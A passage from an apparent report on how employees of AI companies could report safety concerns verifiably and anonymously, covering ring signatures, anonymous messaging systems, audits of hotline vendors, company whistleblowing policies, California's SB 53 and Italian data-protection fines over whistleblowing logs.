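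$$E_k(y_3 \oplus E_k(y_2 \oplus E_k(y_1 \oplus v))) = v.$$

Here $E_k$ is encryption with the key $k$, which anyone who has the report can run forwards or backwards, and $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits. Starting from $v$, the software mixes in each person's $y$ and encrypts after each one, and it has to arrive back at $v$. If the signer is the second person, she can work forwards from one side and backwards from the other until only her own place is empty:

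$$y_2 = E_k(y_1 \oplus v) \oplus E_k^{-1}(y_3 \oplus E_k^{-1}(v)).$$

The recipient scrambles each $x_i$ with the matching public key, hashes the report to get $k$, and checks that the equation holds. An outsider can get as far as step 4 but has no secret key to unscramble the result, so he can't finish the ring.

The recipient can't tell who signed because the number the signer calculated looks as random as the 399 she picked. If the numbers are $b$ bits long, the equation for 400 people has exactly $(2^b)^{399}$ solutions for given $k$ and $v$, and each is equally likely whoever signed. The signature therefore doesn't contain the signer's identity, so no amount of computing power can extract it. Even an employer that seized all 400 secret keys couldn't learn from the signature who made it. A computer powerful enough to break the keys could forge reports, but it still couldn't identify who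 signed the genuine ones.

A ring signature serves both readings of "verifiably", because the employee can rely on a proof that anyone may examine and the recipient can confirm that an employee signed. Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* notes that a journalist who learns too much about a source might have to reveal it under subpoena. With a ring signature, the recipient has no name to reveal. Group signatures, an older method, have a manager who can identify the signer, and in Rivest and colleagues' example, the prime minister may control that manager.

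Ring signatures are also small. With 2,048-bit keys, a common size, a signature for 400 people would take up around 200 kilobytes, less than most phone photos.

The employee can keep the option of proving later that the report was hers, which anonymous reporters often lack when they need to show retaliation. She generates her colleagues' numbers from a secret seed instead of choosing them at random, and can reveal the seed if she ever needs to. However, a powerful enough adversary could identify her by searching for the seed. Signing software from her employer could also secretly generate the numbers from a seed the employer knows, so she needs software whose code somebody independent has read.

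### The list of keys

Mckiev suggested in *Mckiev's Shortform* that a machine-learning company could publish a list of its employees' keys. Any employee could then report unsafe practices and be "100% sure" that nobody could find out who did it. That would be too confident even with perfect mathematics, because the employee's anonymity also depends heavily on the list.

The company could give each employee a slightly different list, with one dummy key changed. A signature includes the list, so management could identify the signer by looking up who received that version. The signature would still prove that the holder of one of 400 keys signed, but the anonymity set would have only one member. To prevent this, the company could publish a single list where everyone can see it, and employees could compare its hash. They would have to do so routinely, perhaps when they join, because an employee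 who asked a colleague to compare hashes out of the blue would draw attention to herself.

The company could also pad the list with invented people. An employee can check her own key and those of colleagues she knows, but at a large company she won't know most of the names. If some are invented, her anonymity set is smaller than the list, and the company can forge reports from "an employee". A regulator who relied on the signatures would have reason to compare the list with payroll records.

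*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for a process open to both current and former employees, so the list has to include people who have left. If the company issued a new list each month without them, a former employee would have to sign with an old list, which would suggest roughly when she left.

The signer can choose her own ring, and her colleagues don't have to agree or even know. She might name only the eight people who knew about a safety evaluation, because that would make her report more convincing. If it's obvious from the report that one of the eight wrote it, she loses little anonymity, because a ring of 400 wouldn't have hidden her any better.

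She can also limit who will find the signature convincing. If she adds a regulator's key to the ring, the regulator knows that it didn't sign the report, so an employee must have. But it can't prove this to anyone else, because it could have made the signature with its own key. The method would therefore suit a tip better than evidence for a court. Rivest and colleagues suggest a two-person version for business emails.

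### Counting signers

Linkable ring signatures add a tag to the original design, which would let an investigator count how many people reported. In a common version, the signer's software computes the tag from the topic $t$ and her secret key $s$ as $h(t)^s$, using arithmetic that makes it infeasible to recover $s$ from the tag. Her tags match if she signs twice on the same topic, but nobody without her key can connect her tags from different topics.

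Linkable signatures would be useful for open letters. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against the military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused to allow. Signers could stay anonymous and the signatures were verified, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). About half of the more than 450 signers chose to be anonymous, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list of signatories to another statement by AI company employees, which had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. A reader who sees "Anonymous — Anthropic" has to trust whoever ran the list. With linkable signatures and suitable lists of keys, any reader could confirm that the anonymous entries came from 267 different employees, and no organiser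 would need to know who they were.

The tag weakens the employee's anonymity, though. Anyone who later obtains her secret key can recompute the tag and show that she signed. If the company issued the keys and kept copies, it could test all 400 in moments and identify her, so staff would have to create their own keys and keep them off work devices. The original design doesn't have this weakness and seems better for a single report about something the recipient can check.

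### Hiding the delivery

A ring signature hides who signed a report, but someone watching the network may still see who sent it. Rivest and colleagues assume that the leaker uses an anonymizing service, but she can't verify how that service behaves.

*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) describes AdLeaks, which is designed to protect whistleblowers from an adversary who sees all internet traffic and may treat a visit to a whistleblowing site as suspicious. Ordinary online advertisements carry code that makes every reader's browser send back an encrypted zero. A whistleblower's modified browser sends a piece of her encrypted report instead, and an eavesdropper can't tell the difference. If AdLeaks works, watching someone's traffic doesn't change the probability that she is the whistleblower (an anonymity delta of zero).

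Roth and colleagues exclude spyware on the whistleblower's computer from their analysis, along with blocking and floods of fake submissions. They assume that she uses a private machine, though they say whistleblowers often make the mistake of using a work computer. She also has to obtain the modified browser without anyone noticing, and one of their ideas was to include it on the discs that came with magazines. She then has to check the digital signature on the installer, in case it is a trap.

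*Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford, 2012) starts from an older idea of David Chaum's. Suppose any one of three colleagues may send a single bit, a 0 or a 1. Each pair flips a coin that the third person can't see. Each person then announces 0 if her two coins match and 1 if they differ, but someone sending a 1 announces the opposite. Each coin affects two announcements, so combining all three cancels out the coins and leaves only the message. The others know that a member sent it, but not which one.

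A single saboteur can disrupt a group's anonymous messaging by announcing nonsense. Verdict prevents this by making members prove that their announcements are well formed. It also uses several servers, and members need to trust only that at least one server is honest, without knowing which. The design assumes an adversary who may watch every network link and control many of the members. With 1,000 users, a round took about 10 seconds, so a company of 400 could run it if enough staff kept the software open.

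Verdict's protection covers only honest members who stay online. It doesn't extend to what they write, or to people who post repeatedly while going on and offline. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues concede that estimating the size of an anonymity set usually requires "inherently untestable assumptions" about how many members are dishonest. So an employee could verify all of Verdict's code and still not know whether she was hidden among 300 honest colleagues or 30.

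In *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (2022), Agrikola, Couteau and Maier studied whether a whistleblower could do without trusted servers altogether. They considered a public conversation in which everyone knows who said what and the adversary can read everything. One participant hides a message in her contributions while the others chat innocently. The researchers proved that no such method can make both delivery and anonymity nearly certain.

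Roughly, an observer can replace someone's last contribution with random noise and see whether the hidden message still comes out. This sometimes makes a difference if that person is the sender, but not if they are a bystander. If it never made a noticeable difference, the observer could replace every contribution with noise, one by one, and the message would still come out, which is impossible.

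Agrikola and colleagues also give a weaker scheme that does deliver the message. It relies on an idealised way of hiding how a program works, and it protects the sender only from adversaries who use far fewer than $c^2$ computing steps, where $c$ is the number of rounds in the conversation. They describe their study as "of a purely theoretical nature". A later paper, *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing*, proved stronger limits, according to its abstract from Northeastern University.

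These results don't apply to a letter in a postbox, because nobody signs for it. But an employee who reports over a network usually has to trust something about the delivery, if only that the machines relaying her message aren't all working together.

### Systems that prove employment

Some working systems let people prove where they work without giving a name. The best documented is StealthNote, an anonymous message board. Lisa A. (2025) describes it in *StealthNote*, on the website of Aztec, a company that develops privacy software. StealthNote doesn't need a list of keys. An employee signs in with her work Google account, and Google returns a signed token containing her name, email address and a hash of her message. Her browser then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This proof shows that Google signed a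 token with this hash and an email address at this company. Anyone can check the proof, and the token never leaves her device.

*Nozee* (Guo and Chung, 2023) described a similar system two years earlier. Fischietto, intended for whistleblowers, also works this way. According to its *How It Works*, the proof reveals only the company's domain and the hash of the report.

To get a token containing that hash, the employee's browser has to send the hash to Google while she is signed in under her own name. If Google keeps a record, it can match the published hash to her account. StealthNote, as Lisa A. describes it, has the same weakness. Mixing a secret random number into the hash would easily fix this, and StealthNote's software may already do so. The employer also administers the employee's Google account, and may be able to see that she used it to sign in to StealthNote.

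Lisa A. mentions no independent security review of StealthNote. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* points out that Aztec hosts the site and can remove posts. According to BitDegree, most early posts were greetings or messages in favour of privacy tools. There seems to be no public example of anyone using StealthNote to report a concern at work.

Two designs from 2026 are closer to what a company would need. In *Unseen at the Gate, Opened Only in Council*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a channel that gives each insider a token proving that she may report. If she asks for the token just before she reports, the server that issued it can trace her by matching the times. Their system, AWARE, instead issues a preliminary token to every registered user on a fixed schedule. She can later prove that she owns one without contacting that server again. Several committee members must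 cooperate to open a report, so a corrupt recipient can't read it alone. In their tests, preparing a one-megabyte report took about 12 milliseconds.

*Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to meet the EU Directive's requirements. The system separates enrolment from reporting and gives reporters pseudonyms tied to people entitled to report. It also allows "controlled identity disclosure", so a reporter has to trust the parties who control disclosure, though the design spreads that trust over several organisations. Both papers are preprints, and neither system appears to be in use at a company.

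### Who would do the checking

Hardly any employees can check a zero-knowledge proof, and most of those who can won't bother, but a designer could argue that one expert can check for everybody. If a cryptographer finds a flaw in public code, all 400 employees benefit, and she needs neither the company's permission nor the name of anyone who plans to report. The employees still have to trust experts, but they can choose which ones, including some who want to expose the company's mistakes.

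This works only if experts actually look, and even then they miss things. Aztec, which published Lisa A.'s article, says elsewhere on its site that its AI tools found critical vulnerabilities in its network software that experts had missed in months of audits. Tools like these may also make checking easier, particularly for employees of AI companies, many of whom write software.

An outside expert is no better able than an employee considering a report to check what happens on a private server. Neither EQS nor NAVEX appears to publish its hotline's code. Even if they did, the expert couldn't tell whether their servers ran that code or what their staff had copied into a log.

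## What an independent auditor can verify

An outside expert can't tell what a hotline vendor's staff have copied into a log, but an auditor can ask to see the log. The auditor can also read the vendor's contract with the employer and question the engineers who run the servers. If the auditor publishes the conclusion, all employees can use it without drawing attention to themselves by checking on their own.

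An independent auditor could readily test OpenAI's claim that it has no way to access the metadata of an anonymous report by checking what OpenAI's administrator accounts on EQS's system display and whether the contract lets OpenAI request more. The auditor could not test Anthropic's phrase "fully anonymous" until somebody specified an adversary.

Auditors provide *assurance*, a stated conclusion about whether a claim holds for a given scope and period, though readers can easily forget those limits.

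### On paper, on one date, or over a period

A vendor may claim that its servers discard the network address of everyone who submits a report. An auditor could reach stronger or weaker conclusions about that claim.

| Conclusion | What it means here | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control is well designed | The planned settings would discard every address | Nobody applied the settings |
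| The control was in place on one date | The servers had those settings on 1 June | An engineer changed them on 2 June |
| The control worked over a period | Tests covering June to May found no failure | The tests missed one, or it came after May |

Many technology companies buy this kind of assurance as a SOC 2 report, which an accountant writes under American professional standards. Management first asserts that its description of the system is fair and its controls are suitable. The accountant then gives an opinion on that assertion. If the report covers how well the controls worked, the accountant also describes the tests and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

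According to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a guide by the audit firm Wolf & Company, a type 1 report covers the design and implementation of controls at a single point in time, while a type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over 6 to 18 months.

A type 2 report is much better evidence, but it covers only a past period. The *SOC 2 Report* (2026) for Discourse, a company that hosts online forums, covers 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. If a hotline vendor had a report with the same dates, an employee who used the hotline in October 2026 would have to assume that nothing important had changed since May.

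An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2026). This schedule shows that auditors return regularly, but a certificate doesn't list what they tested or found.

### Whether the criteria include anonymity

SOC 2 has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None of them is anonymity. "Confidentiality" here means protecting information that a company has agreed to keep confidential, such as a customer's business plan.

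Privacy comes closest, because it concerns how a company collects, keeps and disposes of personal information, which can include a network address. But a company can leave privacy out of the audit. Discourse's report covers only security, and a company could have a report of that kind, or an ISO 27001 certificate, while keeping a well-guarded log of every reporter's address.

NAVEX (2025), whose hotline Anthropic named in its first published policy, announced in December 2025 that it had obtained ISO 27001 certification and already met SOC 2 type 2. NAVEX says elsewhere that its annual SOC 2 report covers "the security measures and facilities" behind its services. Such a report is useful because a break-in could expose reporters, but it isn't evidence that EthicsPoint "strips away" their addresses.

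A vendor that wanted assurance about anonymity could include its anonymity promise in the claims its auditor examines. EQS, for example, could add the promise to PwC's yearly audit of its Integrity Line, because the audit standard, ISAE 3000, can cover almost any claim specific enough to test.

### Why "no logs" is harder to establish than "restricted logs"

If a vendor says that only three engineers can open its address log, an auditor can get the list of accounts with access and compare it with the three names. The auditor might still miss a copy of the log that somebody made earlier.

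If the vendor says it keeps no log of reporters' IP addresses, the auditor has to check every system that might have stored one. An address passes through a firewall and a web server, and perhaps through another company's network. An error-reporting tool may save it when a page crashes, and a backup may copy it. Finding one stored address disproves the vendor's claim, but finding none doesn't prove it, because there may be a system nobody mentioned to the auditor.

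He also has to cover the whole period. Suppose address logging ran by mistake for one week of the year, and the auditor examines 25 days chosen at random. His chance of hitting at least one day of that week is

$$1 - \binom{358}{25} \Big/ \binom{365}{25} \approx 0.39.$$

He would need to examine 127 days to raise it to 95%. A record of every settings change would be quicker to check, if the mistake left a trace there.

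Retaining no data can be hard even for a company that intends to. In a survey for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside testers of its models could ask it to retain none of their data. It added that this isn't always technically possible before a product's release.

A "no logs" claim, if true, would protect a reporter better, since a court can't demand a log that doesn't exist, but an auditor can support it less firmly. At most, the auditor can truthfully report finding no reporters' addresses in certain systems over a certain period. Because someone has checked, that finding should reassure an employee more than an unqualified "no logs" on a sales page.

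### The employer's half of the channel

An auditor hired to examine the vendor checks only the vendor's systems. Even if PwC had proved that EQS discards every address, OpenAI's own web log could still show that only two employees had visited the Integrity Line just before a report arrived.

The employer may also run monitoring software on its laptops, or link to the hotline from an intranet page that staff can open only after logging in. A SOC 2 report may list what the vendor expects its customers to do, but the vendor's auditor doesn't check whether they do it.

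The employer would need a separate audit. The auditor could check whether the people who read reports can also search the web log, and whether anyone would notice if they did. The log probably exists, because companies have good security reasons to record what their laptops connect to. An audit of the employer can therefore usually establish only that access to the log is restricted, which gives a reporter who used a work laptop confidentiality rather than anonymity.

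Neither auditor can do anything about a report that describes a meeting only two people attended.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

In its December 2025 policy, Anthropic promises to verify compliance through "ongoing monitoring" and "both internal and external reviews". AIWI called this the first public commitment by a frontier AI company to monitor and review its whistleblowing system, though it had no details of what Anthropic would measure. Anthropic added periodic testing of the hotline in the February 2026 version.

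Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of any such review or test. AIWI says that Anthropic once informally shared some information about the system's use in a review with METR. Usage figures would show that people send reports, but not whether the hotline hides their identities.

If by testing Anthropic means sending a dummy report and waiting for a reply, the test shows only that the hotline works. To test its anonymity, someone has to try to identify the sender. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees each send a harmless dummy report, and a team with management's usual access can't name any of them. That would be good news, but with only 20 attempts, the team's true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Dummy reports also lack the revealing details that real ones contain. Still, a company could publish such a result without endangering anyone,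 and the test would cover the employer's logs as well as the vendor's.

OpenAI has promised less. In a preliminary review, AIWI judged that OpenAI's January 2026 policy at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found nothing in the policy about performance indicators, monitoring the system, or regular reports to the board, staff or public. It acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of this without writing it down.

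The Future of Life Institute's scores suggest that the rest of the industry is no further ahead. In July 2026 it rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. All nine got 0 for regular third-party audit and certification of the system, including Anthropic, which has promised external reviews. All nine also got 0 for a clear policy on how long they keep reports and how they delete them, so an auditor would have no public promise about deletion to test. The Institute gives 0 whenever it finds no information, so a company with a 0 for audits may still have had a private one.

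Assessors working from documents can also reach opposite conclusions. The Institute gave OpenAI a score of 0 for anonymous reporting with secure two-way communication, while AIWI listed an anonymous option with two-way communication among the strengths of OpenAI's 2024 policy. Perhaps the revised policy described the feature less clearly. An auditor with access to the hotline could check in minutes whether it allows anonymous two-way communication.

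### How companies describe their own anonymity

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to choose the statement that best described their provisions for anonymity and confidentiality. Five companies took part, which Cumming (2025) called "a win for transparency" in the Institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

| Company | Description it chose |
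|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anonymous reporting with technical protections, and confidentiality for named reports |
| Anthropic | Anonymous reporting with technical protections, and confidentiality for named reports |
| Google DeepMind | Anonymous reporting with specific technical measures |
| xAI | Anonymous reporting, with no technical measures specified |
| Z.ai | Skipped the questions on whistleblowing |

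These answers are self-reported and commit the companies to very little, because the Institute's examples of a technical measure were an "anonymous hotline" and an "encrypted system". Any company with a contract for an outside hotline could choose one of the top two answers, regardless of what the vendor logs. The companies did not have to say which adversary the measures work against. OpenAI chose the same description again in 2026.

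Another answer in the survey shows why self-reports need checking. Google DeepMind said that its whistleblowing policy was public and linked to Google's code of conduct, but the Future of Life Institute concluded that the company had no public-facing policy. They disagreed even though anyone can look up whether a document is public. A company's description of its own servers is harder to check, so it deserves more caution.

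### AIWI's transparency levels

AIWI grades companies on what they publish about their whistleblowing systems. At level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy and a contact address. At level 1, it publishes the policy, including who it protects, how investigations work and what guarantees of independence exist. At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of reports that are anonymous. AIWI also wants regular reviews, ideally by a recurring independent auditor, and offers companies free help finding one.

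By design, the levels don't measure quality, because AIWI can't judge a system until the company has made it public. A company could reach level 1 with a bad policy, or level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. This is a sensible way to get companies to publish, but a high level doesn't mean that a channel is safe for reporters.

AIWI's table lists only OpenAI at level 1, though it seems to predate Anthropic's partial policy. No company is at level 2. Publishing this kind of information is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

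Publishing a policy also affects its quality grades. Anthropic scored 0 for the accessibility of its policy in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and 10 in July 2026, after it published the policy. That helped raise its average from 4.7 to 5.7, but a reporter can't infer anything about the hotline's servers from the change.

A company could even reach level 2 without anyone checking whether its hotline is anonymous. The share of anonymous reports is a poor substitute for that check, because a high share could mean that staff trust the hotline to hide them or that they fear their managers. Detailed statistics can also reveal that a report exists. If a company announces that it received one AI safety report between April and June, the head of research learns that somebody complained in those months, while a yearly total would reveal less.

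### The company chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason not to upset it. The usual reply is that they have more to lose from a false opinion than from a lost client, since accountants can be sued or lose their licences.

AI companies already face this question with outsiders who test their models. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its evaluators but never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. OpenAI named METR and two government institutes as the testers with no financial ties to it. It also said it has the final say over what appears in its published reports on its models.

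Payment that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct pressure on an auditor, but the company can still choose what the auditor examines. If a vendor hires an honest accountant to examine security, the report will be honest, but it won't cover anonymity, which is what the reporter wanted to know about.

The company can also limit who reads the auditor's report. Discourse's report is intended only for its management, its customers and others who know enough about its services. If a hotline vendor used the same terms, the employer could read the report as a customer, but the employee it was supposed to reassure probably couldn't. Accountants also write a shorter public version, called SOC 3, but it leaves out the detailed tests.

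Assessors whom the company didn't hire can choose their own questions, but they see only what the company publishes, and the company may object to their work. The Information reported that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

A company could answer most of this objection by letting staff representatives or an outside body choose the auditor and set the scope of the audit, and by publishing the auditor's opinion and any failures found. The company would still pay for the audit, which seems tolerable if it controls neither the scope nor the findings. None of the AI companies appears to have offered this for its hotline.

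### The auditor becomes another person who could identify the reporter

An auditor who reads case files is one more stranger who could expose the reporters. He may copy details into his working papers, which a court could later demand. He may also reveal a reporter's identity by asking her colleagues about the evaluation she described.

An auditor can check most claims about anonymity without real case files, using server settings, access lists, contracts and dummy reports. If a real report turns up in a log, the auditor needs to know whether an address is stored beside it but doesn't need to read the report.

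The auditor does need the case files to judge whether investigators treated people properly, but that is a separate audit, and a company could hire someone else for it. Reading a random sample limits the exposure: if he reads 10 of 40 files, there is a one-in-four chance that he sees any given reporter's file. He is also less likely than a manager to work out who the reporter is from the same file, because he doesn't know who was on leave that week or who objected in last month's meeting.

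The hotline could ask reporters, through their case numbers, whether the auditor may read their files. But reporters who have stopped trusting the hotline may never log in again to answer, so the sample would lean towards people the hotline had served well.

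## What a regulator can verify

A regulator with powers of inspection can choose what to examine and order a company to hand over records, whereas an auditor hired by the company examines what the company decides. The regulator may also be able to fine a company for a false promise. It can receive reports directly too, so employees don't have to rely on their employer's hotline.

The power to demand records would help most where two auditors each see only half of the evidence. A hotline vendor knows when a report arrived, and the employer may log which laptops visited the hotline's website. A regulator with authority over both companies could ask a willing employee to send a dummy report, order both to produce any related records, and check whether the records together identify her. Whether it would do so depends on the law it enforces, and the American laws on AI contain very little about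 anonymity.

### What California requires

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, regulates *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. According to the Labor Code text published by FindLaw, a large frontier developer must have a "reasonable internal process" that lets covered employees report certain concerns to the company "anonymously".

The employee must believe in good faith that her information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's own transparency rules. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who thinks her managers misdescribed a safety evaluation would have to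 connect that to such a danger or breach.

California has made part of the 2024 letter's second principle compulsory, but without the word "verifiably". The section doesn't require anyone to test the process, and it doesn't define "anonymously". The definitions in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* cover terms such as "foundation model" and "frontier developer". A vendor that discards network addresses would presumably satisfy the law, and so might one that stores them and promises not to disclose them. A court might find an intranet form that logs every sender not "reasonable", but someone would first have to discover the log and sue.

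### Who may use the process

According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have legal protection if they report a violation of SB 53, but only covered employees have it for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI finds the boundary between the two groups ambiguous. The rules apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

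The definition affects anonymity as well as legal rights. Suppose a company has 400 staff and regards 25 of them as covered. If it opens its process only to those 25, management knows that any report came from one of them, and each person's chance of being the author rises from 0.25% to 4% before anyone reads the report. The company would do better to let all its staff use the process, which the law doesn't prevent. It should also avoid asking an anonymous reporter to prove that she is covered, since her role could help identify her.

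The section doesn't mention former employees, whom the 2024 letter expressly included.

### Monthly updates to a person without a name

The company must also give the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and on anything it has done in response. It can't do this for someone it can't name unless it has somewhere to leave the message. In practice the law therefore requires a pseudonym, such as a case number with a password. A locked box for unsigned letters wouldn't be enough by itself, although a letter may hide its author better than a web form does. (The company could post its updates on a noticeboard, but the people under investigation would read them too.)

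Regular updates create regular visits. Suppose the reporter checks for them on her work laptop. Each of the other 24 covered employees has a one-in-ten chance of opening the hotline's page in any given month, perhaps because a training course links to it. Over three months, the expected number of those colleagues who visited every month is

$$24 \times 0.1^3 = 0.024.$$

If the employer's web log shows that only one person visited in all three months, that person is very probably the reporter. To avoid this pattern, she can wait and read several updates at once on her own phone. The law requires the company to provide the updates but sets no deadline for reading them.

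### What the directors see

At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. This improves on OpenAI's policy, under which employees decide whether the board hears of a concern. But a report may take up to three months to reach the directors, and the company's staff still handle it first. Saunders wanted every board member to get it at the same time as everyone else.

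Sharing reports also gives more people a chance to recognize the author. A report that accuses an officer or director doesn't have to be shared with that person. But an unaccused officer who attended the meeting in question may receive the text and remember who objected. The statute refers to sharing the "disclosures" and doesn't specify whether a summary without identifying details would be enough.

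The exception for people under accusation can alert them to the accusation. If eight directors receive a packet of reports and the ninth gets nothing, he may guess why. A company could avoid this by sending every director something every quarter, even when there are no reports.

### Who could enforce it

An employee who suspected that her company's process wasn't anonymous could probably sue. The section provides for attorney's fees if she wins, allows temporary injunctions, and directs courts to consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. But she would normally have to sue under her own name, so her employer would learn that she cares a great deal about whether it can identify hotline users.

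In a retaliation case, an anonymous reporter must first show that her report contributed to the action against her, which is harder when the report doesn't carry her name. If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The state's Attorney General may have a better route. Another part of SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is debatable whether a promise about a hotline counts as such a statement. If it does, OpenAI's specific claim about metadata would be easier to disprove than Anthropic's claim of "fully anonymous" reporting, so companies would have a reason to prefer vague promises.

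Under California's law, one way a developer can inform covered employees of their rights is to send each of them a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. The notice could also help with verification by listing what the hotline records about its users and who can read those records. If a company used ring signatures, it could include the hash of the official list of keys in the notice, so that comparing it became routine.

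### Other American laws and bills

New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, doesn't appear to require an anonymous reporting process. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but those would help a reporter only if they cover the reporting channel. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety rules has no obvious reason to look at a hotline's logs. Anthropic might be an exception, since its anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of those rules.

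U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would forbid retaliation against people who report certain dangers or violations involving AI. This would protect a reporter once her employer knows who she is, but the bill wouldn't set a standard for anonymous reporting channels. It doesn't appear to have become law.

A federal law overriding state AI laws, which the White House has urged, could remove California's requirement without replacing it. SB 53's reporting rules are in the Labor Code, so Congress would have to specify in the law, or a court would have to decide, whether they count as AI regulation or employment law.

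### The hospital in Perugia

The best example of a regulator testing a reporting channel is an Italian data protection case that did not involve AI. On 7 April 2022 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined a public hospital in Perugia and ISWEB, the company that supplied the hospital's whistleblowing software, €40,000 each. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, published a summary of the Garante's findings.

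A firewall logged each connection to the hospital's whistleblowing application, so anyone who could read the logs could track the application's users, including potential whistleblowers. The hospital hadn't told employees how it would use their data, and it hadn't assessed the system's risks beforehand, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required. When the official who read the reports handed the job to a successor, the hospital also mishandled the official's login details.

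That last failure matters for confidentiality because an official who has moved to another post can go on reading reports if the old password still works. WhistleblowingIT's *Guida trattamento dati*, an Italian guide to data handling, recommends that employers change the credentials as soon as the official leaves, citing the Perugia decision.

Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, describes the hospital's application as based on open-source software. An expert could have read all of that code and found nothing wrong, because the logging happened in the network around it. ISWEB was fined for failing to set proper terms with the hosting provider that ran its servers, not for the logs.

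An earlier case at Bologna airport was similar, but its logs were more revealing. According to *Italian data protection supervisory authority*, the hotline vendor Hintbox's account of the decision, a firewall recorded employees' visits to the reporting site from workstations and from personal devices on the company network, and kept the records for 90 days. The records included user names as well as IP addresses because the firewall was connected to the company's directory of staff accounts, so an administrator wouldn't have needed to work out whose device it was.

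Ecovis' *Italian DPA fines healthcare facility and their service provider* names aiComply as the airport's supplier. According to Global Law Experts, the two companies were fined more than €60,000 in total, and the application stored and sent its data without encryption. The Garante held that an employer must check that a product protects personal data even if someone else made it, so an employer in Italy can't leave questions about anonymity to its vendor.

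| Case | What the logs showed | Who could have been identified |
|---|---|---|
| Perugia hospital | Connections to the reporting application | Users of the application, including potential whistleblowers |
| Bologna airport | Visits, with IP address and user name | Employees who visited the site over the company network |

These logs recorded visits, not reports, so a curious employee would have looked the same as a whistleblower until somebody compared the times of visits and reports. OpenAI's web logs, if it keeps them, would raise the same question. Another country's authority might give more weight to the security reasons for keeping such logs, but an employer could exclude the hotline's address and still record everything else.

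In October 2025 the Garante reviewed draft whistleblowing guidelines from Italy's anti-corruption authority. *New whistleblowing guidelines reviewed by the Italian Data Protection Authority* (Erboli, 2025) lists the main issues as the risks of using email, how long to keep reports, access controls for shared channels, and mandatory risk assessments carried out with technology providers.

In both decisions, the Garante examined whether the channels protected personal data as the law requires, not whether they kept an advertised promise of anonymity. A regulator can do this even when a company has made no promises.

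### False advertising

Consumer-protection law deals with promises more directly. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the antivirus company Avast of selling detailed records of its users' web browsing after telling them it would share their data only in anonymous, aggregate form. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million.

That case concerned software that people chose for themselves, and it isn't clear how far the same reasoning would protect someone who uses a hotline at work, because the vendor's paying customer is her employer. But NAVEX tells reporters directly that it strips away internet addresses, and they may rely on that claim when deciding whether to report. If the claim were false, it would be odd for the law to protect only the employer.

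### Coming too late

A fine can't make someone anonymous again. Many regulators act only after a complaint, and an employee may never learn that her manager identified her from a log, so she wouldn't know to complain.

The Perugia case is encouraging because it shows that a regulator can act before anyone is harmed. It began with a round of inspections of the whistleblowing systems that Italian employers used most. The Garante fined the hospital because its logs could have exposed a reporter, although DataGuidance's *Italy* (2022) notes that the hospital's system contained no reports at the time of the investigation. A law against retaliation usually can't work this way, because someone must first have suffered retaliation.

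Inspections are rare in most industries. If an authority inspected one employer in a hundred each year and fined every offender it found €40,000, an employer with a faulty log would pay an average of €400 a year in fines. Checking the log for faults would cost many employers more than that.

So few companies develop the most advanced AI models that a regulator could realistically inspect all of their reporting channels every year. If the inspections followed a fixed schedule, a company could not infer from a visit that someone had complained. Each inspection would still have the limits of an audit on a single date.

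### The EU AI Office's channel

An employee can avoid her employer's hotline by reporting to a regulator. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a channel for such reports. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The channel accepts reports from people with a professional connection to the companies the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management among them, as well as employees.

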